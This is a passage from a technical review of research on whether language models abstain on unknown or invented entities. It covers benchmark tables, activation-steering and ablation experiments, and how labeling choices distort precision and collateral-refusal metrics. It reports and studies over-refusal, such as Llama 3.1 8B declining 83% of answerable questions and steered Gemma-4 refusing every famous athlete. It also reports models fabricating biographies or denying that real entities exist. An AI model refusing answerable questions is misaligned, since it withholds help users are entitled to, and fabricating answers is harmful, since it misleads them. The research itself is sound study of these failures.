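| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.7% | 21.5% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |

These models are all from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between the first two columns is more informative. All 13 models in the study accepted recombined names more often, probably because most real species are obscure, so an unfamiliar Latin name doesn't suggest that a species is invented. GPT-4o would seem fairly cautious in a test that used invented bookstores but incautious in one that used invented beetles.

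The last column shows why a benchmark needs real entities too. Llama 3.1 8B rarely accepted an invented entity, but it also declined 83% of the questions it should have been able to answer. Bang and colleagues found a similar problem with Gemma models, which refused to discuss medicines whether or not they existed.

Jung and Gonen varied the question instead. Their benchmark includes models from 2026. The table shows the share of replies in which the models failed to abstain on a subset of 1,200 invented entities.

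| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 20.4% | 16.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 9% of the entities as real when asked directly whether they existed, but described 31% of them when asked what they were. Both questions used the same entities, so spelling can't explain the difference. The wording of a question can therefore change how often a model abstains, even when the label is certain.

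Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four questions. Qwen 3 failed to abstain on 16% of the "where" questions at 14 billion parameters and 43% at 32 billion. Llama 3.1 8B did best, but it also abstained relatively often on common real items, which is consistent with its 83% refusal rate in *HalluLens*.

### From invented names to obscure real ones

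Users are much more likely to ask about real entities that rarely appear in the training text, such as a minor novelist, a village or a local company, than about invented ones like Norlandia. Invented entities are therefore useful mainly to the extent that models treat both kinds the same way.

Jung and Gonen argue that models respond to invented items much as they do to rare real ones. They compared invented items with rare real items, which appear at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, type of item and question. The rates on invented items correlated at 0.777 with those on rare items and at 0.306 with those on common items. When the models abstained on invented and rare items, they usually used the same mix of admitting uncertainty, asking for context and suggesting another name.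 On common items, they more often replied that the question didn't apply.

This is good evidence that a model that often abstains on invented entities will also often abstain on rare ones, but weaker evidence that the two rates are equal. If three models abstain on 30%, 60% and 90% of invented entities but only 10%, 40% and 70% of rare ones, the correlation is 1.0 even though the two rates differ by 20 points for every model. A correlation between averages also can't show that a method picks out the right individual entities.

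Besides not existing, the invented entities in this comparison had names that sounded less like proper names than those of the rare real entities. Two raters scored each name from 1 to 5 on how much it sounded like a specific proper name rather than a general category. The invented entities averaged 2.6 and the rare real ones 3.6. The difference was statistically significant, although the sample had only 12 rare entities.

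Brzezinka's data allow a more direct comparison, though only for one model and 42 athletes per group. Without steering, Gemma-4-12B refused questions about 81% of the obscure real athletes, 64% of the invented ones and 24% of the famous ones. The gap between obscure and invented athletes is only seven people and could be due to chance. If the model mainly relied on names looking fake, one would expect it to refuse more often for invented athletes than for obscure real ones, and these results don't suggest that.

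Findings about activations carry over from invented entities to obscure real ones less well than findings about behavior. The probes in Brzezinka's first study could often distinguish obscure athletes from invented ones, so a direction fitted to famous and invented names could work perfectly on Norlandia but fail on a minor novelist with an ordinary name.

The biggest difference between invented people and obscure real ones is that a model withholds nothing useful by declining to describe an invented person, but it may have useful information about an obscure real one. Gemini-3-Pro often had such information in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. If a method makes a model abstain on every unfamiliar name, a test with only famous and invented entities will give it a perfect score and won't detect any of the correct answers it suppresses.

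Invented entities are therefore best for catching fabrication and comparing models, but a test must include obscure entities to support claims about them. The model will know some of these, so the unknown group should include only those it can't answer questions about. If a method produces abstention on invented entities but not on this group, it is probably responding to how the names look.

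## Steering experiments and the labels behind them

A useful test of steering would apply the same intervention to entities the model can answer questions about and entities it can't, and count the abstentions in each group. Few published experiments do this. Researchers designed most of them to show that a direction can change abstention at all, so they count a model's refusal to answer a question about a famous basketball player as evidence that the direction works rather than as a drawback of using it.

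### Choosing one latent and adding it

Ferrando and colleagues used accuracy labels to choose their latents. They searched every layer of Gemma 2 2B and gave each latent a separation score for each type of entity. For example, a latent that is active on 60% of unknown films and 10% of known films scores 0.5 for films. They ranked latents by their lowest score, so a latent with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would rank below one that scores 0.4 on all four types. They also dropped any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text, since such a latent probably responds to something broader than unfamiliar names.

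This procedure does not use the model's abstentions, and the score counts only whether a latent is active, not how strongly. The search therefore finds a latent associated with the unknown label, but a steering experiment is needed to show whether that latent can affect abstention.

The search picked an unknown-entity latent in layer 15. Ferrando and colleagues added its direction to the residual stream of the chat model, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. They used separate validation questions to choose the strength α, which ranged from 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. On 100 test questions about unknown entities, the steered model abstained almost every time, for all four entity types. When they instead removed the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, abstention fell sharply.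 The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Their sample replies about Leo Barnhorst, one of the unknown players, vary widely with the steering strength. At 100 the model still gave a birthplace (Germany). At 200 it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about a player of that name. At 500, which is within the range they used, it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player. By 1,100 the reply no longer made sense as an answer.

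There is much less evidence from Gemma 2 2B for known entities. The paper shows the steered model refusing a question about one well-known basketball player, but gives no collateral refusal rate. Llama 3.1 8B already refused most questions about unknown entities without steering, so Ferrando and colleagues also asked it 100 questions about known ones. They report that steering with the unknown-entity latent increased refusals, but give the rates only in a chart.

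Their study of the model's attention heads gives a reason to expect many collateral refusals. Certain heads in the later layers read facts from the last token of the name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these heads promote words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors". Adding the unknown-entity latent reduced the attention that later heads paid to the name, even when the entity was known. The reduction was significantly larger than for nine of ten random latents in Gemma 2 2B, all ten in Llama, and only one in Gemma 2 9B. An edit that makes it harder to read facts from a name should interfere with questions about LeBron James as well as Barnhorst.

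### Ordinary values and extreme ones

Che and Li repeated the Gemma 2 2B experiment with the same latent and labels but four times as many questions. They used a steering strength of 400 and had a language model judge the replies instead of matching phrases. Abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. The steered model abstained on 197 questions it had previously answered and answered 13 it had previously abstained on. The increase ranged from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for films.

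In 105 of the 400 steered replies, the model rejected the entity or the premise of the question, for example by saying that no such entity exists. It did so 43 times without steering. These replies count as abstentions and spare the user an invented answer, but many of them probably contain a false statement, because all of these entities come from Wikidata and are real.

Che and Li then asked whether the latent affects abstention at the values it takes without intervention. On questions about unknown entities, those values had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. The published steering raises the latent to about 118, nearly four times that maximum. On another 400 questions about unknown entities, they set the latent to a chosen value at only the last token of the name.

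| Value of the latent | Abstention |
|---|---:|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its ordinary range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 49.0% |

The ordinary value added 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so it may have had no effect. The extreme value added 12.0 points, still far less than the 46 from the published steering, probably because that method also edits every token after the name.

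One explanation is that a very large edit triggers abstention through parts of the model that the latent does not normally influence. If so, the near-total abstention shows that researchers can control the behavior this way, but not that the model uses the latent to decide when to abstain. This affects how far the result should generalize, because a method that amplifies the model's own decision process might spare known entities, while one that overrides it might cause abstention on them too.

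By contrast, Ferrando and colleagues found that removing the direction from the model's weights reduced abstention. The two results may be compatible, because Che and Li edited one token in one layer, while removing a direction from the weights affects all tokens and layers. Che and Li compared narrow and broad edits using another direction, fitted to prompts that instruct the model to answer or refuse. Setting that direction to zero at one token and layer lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The unknown-entity latent may therefore contribute more to ordinary abstention than editing one token reveals.

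### Giving a known entity an unknown entity's value

Che and Li also ran a test that yields abstention rates on known entities. They paired each known entity with an unknown one of the same type, for example one film with another, and asked the same kind of question about both. They then copied a value from one question to the other. Copying from the unknown entity's question to the known entity's tests whether the value is enough to cause abstention, and copying in the other direction tests whether abstention depends on it.

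They did this with the published latent and with two directions of their own, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.1 8B. Each direction was the difference between the model's average activations for unknown and known entities, fitted on other entities. They used 148 pairs for Gemma and 400 for Llama.

| Edit | Known entities: before → after | Unknown entities: before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published latent, Gemma 2 2B | 30.4% → 33.8% | 58.1% → 56.1% |
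| Difference of averages, Gemma 2 2B | 30.4% → 37.8% | 58.1% → 41.2% |
| Difference of averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% → 70.0% | 74.8% → 71.8% |

Both models abstained on about 30% of the known entities before any steering. Some of the refusals on known entities in a steering experiment are therefore not caused by steering, and a study that reports only the steered rate will overstate the effect. For Gemma, one likely cause of the unsteered abstentions is that the labels come from the base model while the chat model answers the questions.

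The published latent had little effect in either direction, and all of its intervals include zero, which is consistent with the experiment on ordinary values. In Llama, copying over an ordinary value more than doubled abstention on known entities, to 70%, nearly the rate for unknown ones. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use steering in practice, because it shows that even an edit that isn't extreme can cause collateral refusals.

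Copying the known value into unknown entities, however, barely reduced Llama's abstention. The unknown value is therefore almost sufficient to cause abstention in Llama but hardly necessary for it, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the same method and kind of label produced a direction with the opposite pattern. Copying the known value removed 61% of the natural gap between known and unknown entities, while copying the unknown value reproduced only 27% of it.

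Che and Li applied the strong published steering only to unknown entities and copied the value associated with abstention only into questions about known entities. Because the two edits differ greatly in strength, comparing the 79.0% with the 33.8% would be a mistake.

Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests why known entities might be so easily affected. When Haiku acts as an assistant, features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default. "Known entity" features suppress them, allowing it to answer. When the researchers activated features for known answers while Haiku processed a question about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, it named a sport instead of declining.

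If other models work in a similar way, steering toward "unknown" can cause a refusal just by weakening the familiarity that normally holds refusals back for every known entity. But Lindsey and colleagues traced individual prompts with hand-picked names, so their work gives no rates for known or unknown entities.

### Steering by familiarity

Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B with a direction based on popularity and invention. He averaged the activations for 42 famous athletes and subtracted the average for 42 obscure and 42 invented ones. The result points from unfamiliar to familiar names. He then added it to layer 30 at every position while the model wrote its answer:

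x_new = x + α · (‖x‖ / √3840) · d

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the residual-stream vector, 3,840 is the number of entries in that vector, and d is the direction scaled to length 1. A positive α makes the athlete seem more familiar, and a negative α makes the athlete seem less familiar. The added vector's length is 24 / √3840, or 39%, of ‖x‖ at α = −24, and 13% at α = +8. Both edits are much smaller than the one Ferrando and colleagues used, though Brzezinka applied his at more positions.

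| Athletes | Unsteered | More familiar (α = +8) | Less familiar (α = −24) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | No rate given |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | No rate given |

The model abstained steadily more often on the famous athletes as steering made them seem less familiar, until it refused all 42 (95% interval 92–100%). When Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete instead of taking the most probable one, the average refusal rate was 97.6%. He reports that refusals also reached their ceiling among the obscure and invented athletes, so at this strength the model refused to answer about nearly every athlete, whether or not it knew them.

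Steering the opposite way along the same direction removed every refusal about the obscure and invented athletes. The model then wrote fluent biographies for all of them, compared with 27% before steering.

Brzezinka also added random directions of the same length. These never produced a refusal, but at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, they made all the model's output nonsense. This rules out the idea that any large addition causes refusals, though the familiarity direction may still reflect fame or how invented names look.

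Without steering, the model refused 24% of the famous athletes. Among the famous names, a measure of activation dispersion ranked refused athletes as less familiar than answered ones with an AUROC of 0.955, so the popularity label is probably wrong for some of the refused athletes.

### A second direction, fitted to refusals

Brzezinka built another direction using only the obscure and invented athletes. He averaged the layer-44 activations for those the model refused to describe and subtracted the average for those it described anyway. This method labels the athletes by the model's behavior rather than its knowledge.

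He compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine was −0.14, an angle of about 98 degrees. Random pairs of directions in this space typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so the relationship is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak. The minus sign makes sense because one direction points toward familiar names and the other toward refusals. The cosine might be close to zero partly because the directions come from different layers, 30 and 44, where the model can represent the same information differently.

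The two directions also have different effects in the same model. Steering along the first, which was fitted to familiarity, can make the model refuse questions about everyone. Steering away from refusal along the second, which was fitted to refusals, cut refusals from 81% to 40% for obscure athletes and from 64% to 31% for invented ones at α = −12. Steering toward refusal added only 5–7 percentage points in those groups, where refusals are useful, and caused no unwanted refusals for famous athletes.

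Familiarity can't be the only influence on Gemma-4's refusals, because without steering it refused 52–64% of questions about people but only 3% about cities. The steering experiment covered only athletes, a category in which the model already tends to refuse. Steering that makes it refuse questions about every famous athlete might have much less effect on questions about a city like Warsaw.

### Detecting an invention and refusing to answer

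Galeone and colleagues used invention labels to test whether the direction that best detects an invented entity is also the one that makes the model refuse. They worked mainly with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

They built both directions from the model's output vocabulary, where each word has a direction that makes the model more likely to write it. For detection, they averaged the directions of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". For refusal, they averaged the directions of words such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes" and "is". The cosine between the detection and refusal directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees.

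They treat this as a small but real alignment, because it is about six times what they expect by chance and ranges only from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. But their word lists overlap. "I" is on the cautious side of both contrasts and "The" is on the confident side of both, while "It" is cautious in one and confident in the other. The detection lists have five words each and the refusal lists four, so each shared word contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20. If all the words' directions had equal length and were at right angles to each other, the overlap alone would give

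cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

where 0.4 and 0.5 are the squared lengths of the two contrasts. Real word directions are not at right angles, so this is only a rough check. Still, the choice of words could explain most of the alignment and its stability across models. The main finding, that the directions are far from identical, stands.

Galeone and colleagues also built a detection direction from activations, by subtracting the average for real entities from the average for invented ones. It separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it to the residual stream made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. In the same model, Che and Li's direction, based on accuracy labels, changed abstention as expected. The labels might explain the difference, but so might the position, since Che and Li read and edited activations at the name, while Galeone and colleagues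 read them at the end of the prompt.

Amplifying a sparse autoencoder latent also failed to change refusals. The latent was active on 88% of invented entities and no real ones, but multiplying its activation by up to 50 only reduced the number of correct answers by two. Ferrando and colleagues had succeeded with a different latent, in an earlier layer, by adding a very large fixed vector. Evidently, a latent that detects unknown entities well may not work for steering.

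### Rotating toward refusal

To combine detection with refusal, Galeone and colleagues turned the detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction:

rotated direction = cos 15° × detection direction + sin 15° × remaining part of refusal direction

The rest is the component of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. Since cos 15° is 0.97 and sin 15° is 0.26, the combined direction is still mostly the detection direction. The researchers added it at strengths of 10 and 15. At strength 15, the added vector is about a fifth as long as the residual stream in the last layers.

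| Questions | Number | Refused, unsteered | Refused, strength 10 | Refused, strength 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious inventions | 30 | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| Plausible inventions | 30 | 13% | 33% | 60% |
| Real entities | 55 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This experiment comes closest to a complete test, because it applies the same edit to both groups and counts refusals in each. The results at the higher strength are encouraging. Refusals of plausible inventions rose from 4 to 18 out of 30, and the model wrongly refused only one of the 55 real questions, about Hieronymus Bosch's painting *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. With so few questions, the true rate of wrong refusals could still be almost 10%. The result also covers only facts that the model knows well, because the set has almost no real entities that it doesn't know.

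The rotation may contribute little to the effect. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the unrotated detection direction produced refusals on 85% and the rotated one on 90%, a difference of one question. On a set of 100 invented entities, the unrotated direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no false refusals on 50 real ones. Galeone and colleagues did not run the unrotated direction on the harder set, so the two directions have not been compared directly there.

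Small tests on other models gave mixed results. With 15 invented and 15 real entities, steering raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's refusal rate on the invented ones to 93% and did not harm any answers about the real ones. Llama 3.2 1B already refused to answer about all the invented entities, and steering in the opposite direction made it fabricate answers about 80% of them. Steering had little effect on Gemma 2 9B.

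The contrast between one false refusal in 55 and Brzezinka's 42 out of 42 doesn't show that one kind of direction is more selective than the other. Brzezinka increased the steering strength until refusals reached their ceiling, while Galeone and colleagues stopped well below it. Their models and questions also differ, and Gemma-4 refused a quarter of the famous athletes before steering began. A fair comparison would tune both methods to the same abstention rate on unknown entities and then compare their false refusals.

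### More wrong answers instead of better abstention

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for similar latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason before answering. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for an ordinary probe. Steering with this latent did not measurably change how well the model's refusals matched what it didn't know (refusal calibration).

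Vicentino then ablated 200 latents at once, removing their contribution to the model's activations. These were only 0.3% of the dictionary, but the effect was 4–8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating 200 random latents. This statistic alone does not establish that the latents control calibration.

After the ablation, the share of wrong answers for entities labeled known rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct answers fell from 8% to zero. The remaining replies, which were neither correct nor incorrect, fell from 30% to 23%. If most of those were abstentions, the ablation lowered the collateral refusal rate while making the model less reliable. A lower collateral refusal rate is therefore an improvement only if the model also answers correctly, so studies need to report accuracy on known entities as well.

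An accuracy of 8% is strange for entities that are supposed to be known. A Claude model judged whether the answers were correct, but the abstract doesn't give the rule for labeling the entities. Such low accuracy would be very surprising on questions similar to those used for labeling under Ferrando and colleagues' two-attribute rule. The labels may instead be based on fame or come from another model, or the judge may have been unusually strict. If the model never knew most of these entities, the ablation mainly made it give confident wrong answers about entities it didn't know, and the rates are weak evidence of how steering affects answers about entities it does know.

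*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports both the gain in abstention and the loss in accuracy from steering, but its labels mark unanswerable questions, such as one about an object missing from a picture, instead of unknown entities. Steering a model that takes images and text raised correct abstention on one set of unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%.

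### The experiments side by side

Percentages are abstention rates before and after the intervention unless the table says otherwise.

| Study | Label | Model | Intervention | Unknown entities | Known entities | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Accuracy | Gemma 2 2B | Add one latent at about twice the length of the residual stream | Almost 100% after steering | One refusal shown as an example | Collateral refusal rate |
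| Che and Li, published steering | Accuracy | Gemma 2 2B | Add the same latent at strength 400 | 33.0% → 79.0% | Not tested | Collateral refusal rate |
| Che and Li, copied values | Accuracy | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B | Give known entities the value of unknown ones along an averaged direction | Not tested with this edit | 30.4% → 37.8% (Gemma), 30.0% → 70.0% (Llama) | Effect of the same edit on unknown entities |
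| Lindsey and colleagues | Names picked by hand | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Activate known-answer features | Names a sport for Michael Batkin | Individual examples only | Rates for both groups |
| Brzezinka | Popularity and invention | Gemma-4-12B | Make athletes less familiar (α = −24) | Reaches its ceiling, no rate given | 24% → 100% | Other kinds of entity, athletes not used for fitting |
| Galeone and colleagues | Invention | Gemma 2 2B | Add the rotated direction at strength 15 | 40% → 73% (obvious), 13% → 60% (plausible) | 0 → 1 of 55 | Real entities the model doesn't know |
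| Vicentino | Not stated in the abstract | Qwen3.6-27B | Ablate 200 latents | No rate in the abstract | Wrong answers 62% → 77%, correct answers 8% → 0% | Labeling rule, abstention rates |

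## How the label changes steering precision and collateral refusals

Steering precision and the collateral refusal rate both depend on how the researcher labels the entities, so the same responses from a steered model can get very different scores. A made-up set of responses shows how large the difference can be.

### The same responses with imperfect labels

Suppose a steered model gets one question about each of 1,000 entities, of which 600 are known to it and 400 are unknown. It abstains on 320 of the unknown entities (80%) and 60 of the known ones. If every label is right, steering precision is 320 / 380, or 84.2%, and the collateral refusal rate is 60 / 600, or 10%.

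Suppose the researcher mislabels 40 of the unknown entities as known and 150 of the known ones as unknown, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the model's responses. The model then abstains on 32 of the 40 and 15 of the 150.

| | Abstained | Answered | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labeled unknown | 288 + 15 = 303 | 207 | 510 |
| Labeled known | 45 + 32 = 77 | 413 | 490 |

Precision drops to 303 / 380, or 79.7%, and the collateral refusal rate rises to 77 / 490, or 15.7%.

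Compared with perfect labels, precision would fall to 75.8% if only the 40 unknown entities were mislabeled, but rise to 88.2% if only the 150 known ones were, because 15 unwanted abstentions would then count as appropriate. An overly strict rule for labeling entities as known can therefore make steering look more precise than it is. A sign of this problem would be a drop in the abstention rate on entities labeled unknown, here from 80% to 61%.

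Strict grading is a realistic cause of such mistakes. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared automated graders with human judgments on 900 question-answer pairs. Graders that in effect checked answers closely against a reference erred mostly by marking correct answers as hallucinations. A correct answer can include true information that the reference lacks.

### A rule for the collateral refusal rate

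Let a be the share of the labeled-known group that the model doesn't really know. Let r_U be its abstention rate on those entities and r_K its abstention rate on the ones it does know. In a group of N entities, the mislabeled ones contribute a·N·r_U abstentions and the others contribute (1 − a)·N·r_K. Dividing the total by N gives

measured collateral refusal rate = a·r_U + (1 − a)·r_K

In the example, a is 40 / 490, or 8.2%, so the measured rate is 0.082 × 80% + 0.918 × 10% = 15.7%.

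The measured collateral refusal rate exceeds the true one by a·(r_U − r_K), where a is the share of entities labeled known that are actually unknown, and r_U and r_K are the abstention rates on unknown and known entities. The error is therefore largest for the methods that best distinguish the two groups, and it is zero for a method that abstains on half of each. A perfect method, which abstains on every unknown entity and no known one, would have a measured rate of a instead of zero.

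If a researcher labels the more popular half of Brzezinka's 240 Polish entities as known, at least 113 of those 120 labels contradict Qwen3-14B's answers. A perfect steering method for Qwen3-14B would then appear to refuse at least 94% of known entities.

The rule can also test whether wrong labels from the base model explain the unsteered abstentions in Che and Li's paired test, where the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstained on 45 of 148 entities labeled known (30%). If wrong labels explained all 45, r_K would be zero and a·r_U would equal 30%. The model abstained on 58% of the entities labeled unknown, so r_U is probably between 58% and 100%, which would make 30% to 52% of the "known" labels wrong. An error rate that high is possible, but it seems more likely that the chat model also abstains on some questions it could answer.

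Mislabeled entities may not behave like other unknown ones, because many are probably borderline cases that a model might partly recognize. If the model in the example abstained on only 20 of the 40 mislabeled entities, the measured collateral refusal rate would be 13.3%. If it abstained on all 40, the rate would be 17.3%. The rule holds in both cases, as long as r_U is the abstention rate on the mislabeled entities themselves.

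### One set of athletes, two definitions of "known"

The scores below evaluate Gemma-4-12B's real responses under two labels. They are recalculated from Brzezinka's refusal rates and describe the model's ordinary abstentions, without steering. The model refused questions about 10 of 42 famous athletes, 34 of 42 obscure ones and 27 of 42 invented ones, for a total of 71 refusals.

| Athletes labeled known | Precision | Collateral refusal rate |
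|---|---:|---:|
| Famous only | 61 / 71 = 86% | 10 / 42 = 24% |
| Famous and obscure | 27 / 71 = 38% | 44 / 84 = 52% |

Most of the model's refusals count as appropriate under a label based on fame, but as errors under a label based on whether the athlete exists. If the model can't describe the obscure athletes, half of the athletes labeled known in the second row are actually unknown to it, and the rule gives 0.5 × 81% + 0.5 × 24% = 52%.

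Accuracy labels would change the measured precision again, but they can mislead. In Brzezinka's larger dataset, Gemma-4-12B refused 533 of 1,200 attempts at questions about real entities and 246 of 400 about invented ones. If real entities count as known, 246 of the 779 refusals were about unknown entities, so precision is 32%. But of the real entities the model answered questions about, it got only 13 mostly right. If a researcher labeled only those 13 as known, precision would be close to 100%.

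Part of that improvement is automatic, since a model can't refuse most questions about an entity and also answer most of them correctly. Labels made from a chat model's own answers therefore can't be used to measure how often it refuses questions it could answer correctly before steering. They are better suited to measuring the abstentions that steering adds, because if the unsteered model answers a question correctly and the steered model abstains, steering caused the abstention.

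### Why a different label barely changes one steering result

Galeone and colleagues applied the same edit to invented and real entities, so their results give both scores under steering. The figures below come from converting their percentages back into counts.

| | Unsteered | Strength 10 | Strength 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented entities refused, of 60 | 16 | 27 | 40 |
| Real entities refused, of 55 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
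| Steering precision | 100% (no steering) | 100% | 40 / 41 = 98% |
| Share of invented entities refused | 27% | 45% | 67% |

The unsteered model already had perfect precision, since none of its 16 refusals concerned a real entity. Steering improved coverage, the share of unknown entities on which the model abstains.

An accuracy label would change this result only slightly. The unsteered model gave wrong answers to four of the ten questions about odd-sounding real places. Moving those four places to the unknown group leaves precision at 40 / 41, because the steered model didn't refuse any of the questions about them. Coverage falls from 40 / 60 (67%) to 40 / 64 (62.5%), and the collateral refusal rate rises from 1 / 55 to 1 / 51.

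Relabeling an entity changes precision only if the model refuses to answer questions about it. The two labels for Brzezinka's athletes differ for the obscure ones, which Gemma-4 refused to answer questions about most often. The labels for Galeone and colleagues' questions differ for four places that the model never refused to answer questions about.

The result might be much less stable with a wider range of entities. Suppose the test also included 40 real entities that the model couldn't answer questions about, and steering made it refuse 24 of them, the same 60% as for plausible inventions. If every real entity counted as known, precision would be 40 / 65 (62%) and the collateral refusal rate would be 25 / 95 (26%). If those 40 counted as unknown, they would be 64 / 65 (98%) and 1 / 55 (2%).

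### Estimates under accuracy labels

The published results of steering experiments with accuracy labels aren't enough to calculate precision. Che and Li measured 79.0% abstention on unknown entities under strong steering but didn't apply the same steering to known entities.

The paired test isn't a reliable source for the missing rate. The unsteered chat model abstained on 33% of the unknown entities in the steering experiment but 58% of those in the paired test, even though both used the same model and labeling rule. The questions must have differed in some way that affects abstention, such as the mix of entity types.

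The paired test allows a rough estimate of precision after steering for Llama 3.1 8B. Before any edit, the model abstained on 299 of 400 unknown entities and 120 of 400 known ones, which gives a precision of 71%. Copying an unknown entity's value into each known entity's question raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280. If the same edit left abstentions on unknown entities at 299, precision would fall to 299 / 579, or 52%, barely above the 50% expected from abstaining at random on this evenly split test. Assuming no change for unknown entities seems reasonable, because they already have values typical of their group, but nobody has tested it.

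### The mix of entities

Even with perfect labels, precision depends on the share of test entities that are unknown. At the example's abstention rates of 80% and 10%, precision would be as follows.

| Share of test entities that are unknown | Steering precision |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 89% |
| 40% | 84% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 7% |

A model that abstains on everything has a precision equal to the share of entities labeled unknown. Brzezinka's strongest steering made Gemma-4 refuse questions about all 42 famous athletes, and refusals also reached their ceiling for the other 84. If that means the model refused all 126, its precision is 84 / 126, or 67%, when only the famous athletes are labeled known.

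Promising results have the same problem. Galeone and colleagues' steered model abstained on 67% of invented entities and 1.8% of real ones. If only a tenth of users' questions concerned unknown entities, precision would be 80%. With so few test questions, the true rate of wrong refusals could be nearly 10%, which would lower precision to about 43%.

The collateral refusal rate depends on which known entities are in the test. Without steering, Gemma-4 refused 44% of the time across all four types of real entity in Brzezinka's larger dataset. Leaving out cities, where it almost never refused, raises the rate to 58%. Two studies that use the same labeling rule can therefore report different collateral refusal rates because one includes more cities.

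### Discarded cases

Researchers can also improve both scores by leaving out entities that are hard to label. In the example with 1,000 entities, suppose 100 of the unknown entities and 150 of the known ones are borderline, and the model abstains on 60 of those 100 and 45 of those 150. Without the borderline entities, it abstains on 260 of 300 unknown entities and 15 of 450 known ones. Precision rises from 84.2% to 94.5%, and the collateral refusal rate falls from 10% to 3.3%. Unknown entities still make up 40% of the set, so a change in their share doesn't explain the improvement.

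Ferrando and colleagues discard entities for which the model gets exactly one attribute right, and Che and Li's tests inherit this choice. The results therefore apply to entities with relatively clear labels. Steering might work less well on the discarded entities, but the reported abstention rates don't cover them.

Discarding cases is less of a problem when researchers do it only to find a direction. Hasanov and colleagues used only unanswerable questions for which the unsteered model had correctly chosen "Unanswerable" to find abstention features. To find commitment features, they used only answerable questions that it had got right. This ties each feature to the model's behavior as well as to a label. But the examples leave out the unanswerable questions that the model wrongly answered, which are the cases steering is supposed to fix.

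### What counts as abstaining

Che and Li measured abstention in the same 400 steered responses with a phrase list and with a judge, and got rates of 92.3% and 79.0%. On the unsteered responses, the two methods gave nearly the same result, 130 and 132 abstentions. A researcher who checked the phrase list only on unsteered responses could therefore have concluded that it was accurate. Steering appears to raise the abstention rate by 60 percentage points when measured with the phrase list, but by 46 when measured with the judge.

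One possible reason is that strong steering produces mixed replies, where the model apologizes for lacking information and then answers anyway. Che and Li told their judge to count any reply that gives a substantive answer as an answer, however much the model hedges. A phrase list can't implement that rule, and it can also miss abstentions if steering produces unusual wording, as Brzezinka acknowledges about his own list.

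A judge's errors matter most when true collateral refusals are rare. Che and Li compared their judge with two human annotators on 574 responses and found a balanced accuracy of 0.94, which is the average of its accuracy on abstentions and its accuracy on other responses. Suppose both are 94% and a steered model truly abstains on 1% of known entities. The judge would then report

0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 99% = 6.9%

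Most of the reported refusals would be grading errors. Reading every apparent refusal about a known entity would catch these errors, and there should be few enough refusals to make this practical.

Scoring factual answers causes similar problems for accuracy labels and probes trained on them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) labeled answers in two ways, by word overlap with a reference answer and with a language-model judge. For one hallucination detector on a Llama model, switching to the judge raised the AUROC from 0.688 to 0.741 on one set of questions and lowered it from 0.738 to 0.730 on another. The detector's scores don't depend on the labels, so better labels can raise or lower its measured performance even though the detector hasn't changed.

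### Labels used to find the direction

Changing the labels used for scoring reclassifies the same responses, while changing the labels used to fit the steering direction can change the direction and therefore the responses themselves. Evidence about the effect of fitting labels is much weaker, because studies that change them usually change other things too.

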